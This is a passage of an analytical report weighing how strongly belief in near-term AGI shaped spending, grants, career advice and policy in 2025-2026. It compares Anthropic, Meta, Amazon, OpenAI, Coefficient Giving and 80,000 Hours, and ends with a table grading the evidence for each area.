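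According to Fortune (2026), Amodei was confident that the technical milestone was near but less sure when revenue would follow. His interviewer objected that Anthropic's purchases were also consistent with believing AI was ten years from earning trillions of dollars. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to imagine the industry not earning trillions before 2030. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary on the interview, accepts parts of both positions. It says that Anthropic's actions don't fully reflect its optimism, but that a company growing this fast can fail if it overextends.

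Of these two companies, the one whose chief executive expects AGI sooner has less money to lose and has been more cautious. What a company can afford, and what would happen to it if it were wrong, can influence its decisions more than when it expects AGI. Anthropic's history supports this. Amodei's timeline hardly changed during 2026, but the company took on enormous computing commitments as its revenue grew, because it could then afford to act on more of what he believed.

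Belief explains more of Meta's spending on data centers than Amazon's. Second Order's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said it was sold out into 2028. ServerNews' *AWS нарастила выручку на 39 %, но ускорили развитие и конкуренты* (2026) reports that AWS revenue rose 39 percent to almost $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon could justify new data centers with those orders alone. Meta builds mainly for its own products and models, and Second Order reports that it was selling $35 billion of stock. With fewer outside customers waiting, Meta relies more on expectations about future AI, as Zuckerberg told investors. Its advertising business can also use the chips, so belief is only part of the explanation even there.

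### Comparisons outside business

Governments are harder to compare, because officials' beliefs about AGI are hard to separate from their politics. Some of Biden's officials took near-term AGI more seriously than some of Trump's advisers did, but the two administrations also disagreed about regulation in general, so their timelines may have had little effect on policy.

Wargames are closer to experiments because the people running them can vary what participants believe. Sarma and colleagues cite exercises from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations changed dramatically depending on how they defined AGI and how soon they expected it to arrive. These exercises are good evidence that timelines can change what people advise, but weaker evidence about why real governments acted, because the participants didn't have to find the money or win a vote.

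For donors, the most useful comparison is between Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants and its global health funding, which it also increased greatly in 2026 without citing AGI timelines. Most of the growth in the safety grants could therefore have come from having more money to spend. But more money doesn't explain why Coefficient has a separate team for projects that would be especially useful if transformative AI arrives soon.

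There is no comparable pair of career organizations. Many charities saw the same AI models that 80,000 Hours did and kept their old focus, but most had been set up to do one thing, such as fight malaria. A better comparison would be another general careers adviser that had also ranked AI first but expected AGI around 2050.

### What people say about their reasons

People who raise money for AI have an incentive to say that AGI is close. In January 2025, the month OpenAI announced Stargate, Sam Altman wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Wiblin counts that statement among the causes of that winter's excitement. In March, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It did so in a submission about national AI policy, which affects its business. Sarma and colleagues warn that the companies investing most are often those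 making the boldest predictions. Their spending and their forecasts reinforce each other, so the two aren't independent evidence.

Others have reasons to keep quiet about AGI. A minister who expects it in three years may prefer to talk about next year's models because that sounds less strange. A chief executive whose shareholders want steady profits may emphasize cloud customers. Silence about AGI is therefore weak evidence of what officials or executives believe.

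Statements that work against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. The head of Coefficient's AI safety grantmaking said that most of its grants would be worth making even if AGI were far off, which weakens the case for hurrying. Amodei admitted buying less computing power than his forecast might justify. 80,000 Hours told readers that AGI by 2030 had become less likely, while asking them to change careers because it might be near. These statements suggest that belief that AGI was near had a limited effect on grants and computing purchases, and a larger one on career advice.

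It also matters when people gave their reasons. Before anyone knew how his ranking would turn out, Marius Hobbhahn ranked alignment projects for a world where AI would replace top researchers in 2027. Karnofsky defended Open Philanthropy's early thinking years later, in reply to an accusation. Both accounts may be accurate, but Hobbhahn could not have adjusted his reasons to fit later events.

### How strong the evidence is

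The grades below rate the evidence that belief in near AGI had its own effect. "Strong" means the action would very probably not have happened in the same form if people had expected AGI decades later. "Moderate" means belief probably changed the size, speed or content of the action, though something else could explain much of the change. "Weak" means people would probably have done nearly the same thing anyway, or we can't tell from the evidence.

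| Area | Grade | Strongest rival cause | Data that could change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career advice at 80,000 Hours | Strong | It had ranked AI first since 2016 | Internal plans for a much later AGI date |
| Speed of safety grants | Moderate | More money, with new donors expected | The date of each grant and the grantmaker's timeline |
| Deadlines in alignment research | Moderate | Better models to experiment on | Researchers' timelines matched to their projects |
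| Proposals to slow AI | Moderate | Attacks by AI agents | Company discussions from before the attacks |
| AI developers' computing contracts | Moderate | Fast revenue growth | The revenue and AGI scenarios behind each contract |
| Hyperscalers' data centers | Weak, but moderate for Meta | Customer demand | Spending when revenue and forecasts diverge for a year or more |
| Government AI institutes | Weak | Surprise at ChatGPT | Officials' advice to ministers in 2023 |
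| AI laws | Weak | Harms and abilities people could already see | Records of how drafters chose their thresholds |
| Share prices and bond yields | Weak | Expected profits from AI | Investors' AGI dates matched to their holdings |

Anthropic's founders and the field's first donors, who acted before there was much AI revenue, would also receive a strong grade.

80,000 Hours receives this grade even though it kept its strategy when its forecast moved later, because the forecast moved by only a few years and was still far earlier than 2060. If it had expected AGI in 2060, it would have had time to build a second organization for AGI careers and keep the first as it was. It also had no AI products to sell, and it accepted criticism and a narrower audience to act quickly. The grade doesn't cover the students and workers it advises, because nobody has collected good data on why they changed their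 plans.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two explanations for hyperscalers' spending besides a considered belief that AGI is near. A company may spend because it would be catastrophic to fall behind a rival that built transformative AI first. A handful of very rich companies may also have few other investments that look as attractive. The first explanation still requires some belief that a rival could succeed, though a small probability may be enough.

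The second explanation, that companies are just looking for somewhere to put spare cash, has become less convincing. 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026) describes cloud companies whose order books run into 2028 and whose free cash flow has turned negative, so they have to sell stock or bonds to pay for data centers.

Chip rents also point to demand, because people rent chips to use them now. Wiblin reports that the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, even though newer chips were available and computing power usually gets about 30 percent cheaper each year. Some renters are developers training future models, so the rise doesn't only reflect ordinary demand, but it began just as AI agents became useful to programmers.

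The amount invested in AI is weak evidence of investors' motives. Sarma and colleagues note that Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade, while the largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Today's investors are clearly serious, but their aim could be to sell software to businesses rather than to build AGI.

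AI developers receive a higher grade than the cloud companies that serve them because OpenAI signed about $1 trillion of contracts in 2025, when its revenue was a tiny fraction of that. Ordinary growth might eventually have paid for the contracts, but OpenAI committed itself before it could know whether it would. Most of the developers' computing goes into future models, but this is weaker evidence because they would need to do a lot of that research even if AGI were far away. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a company that only served its current models would fall behind and lose its customers.

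The belief that AGI was near influenced the content of the slowdown proposals more than their timing, which the events of that summer explain better. Amodei's waiting period for new models would serve little purpose if automated AI research were decades away, but outside testing and better security would still be sensible. Jensen Huang of Nvidia could see the same models and opposed a slowdown, but he sells the chips, so his view doesn't show what a disinterested person who expected AGI later would have wanted.

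The weak grades for governments apply to their decisions to create institutes and pass laws. Belief in near AGI influenced the details more clearly, through the researchers Hogarth hired and the tests for loss of control they planned. Both grades would rise if 2023 advice to ministers turned out to include AGI dates, or if drafters turned out to have chosen a compute threshold because they expected AGI at about that scale.

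The AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 10, 2026 offer another chance to test the effect of belief on spending. The hyperscalers will probably give investors new spending plans in January 2027, which outsiders can compare with the October ones. If those plans rise, however, revenue and scarce chips could again explain the increase. If companies kept raising their spending for a year or more while AI revenue slowed and forecasts kept moving earlier, that would be much better evidence that they were building for AGI.
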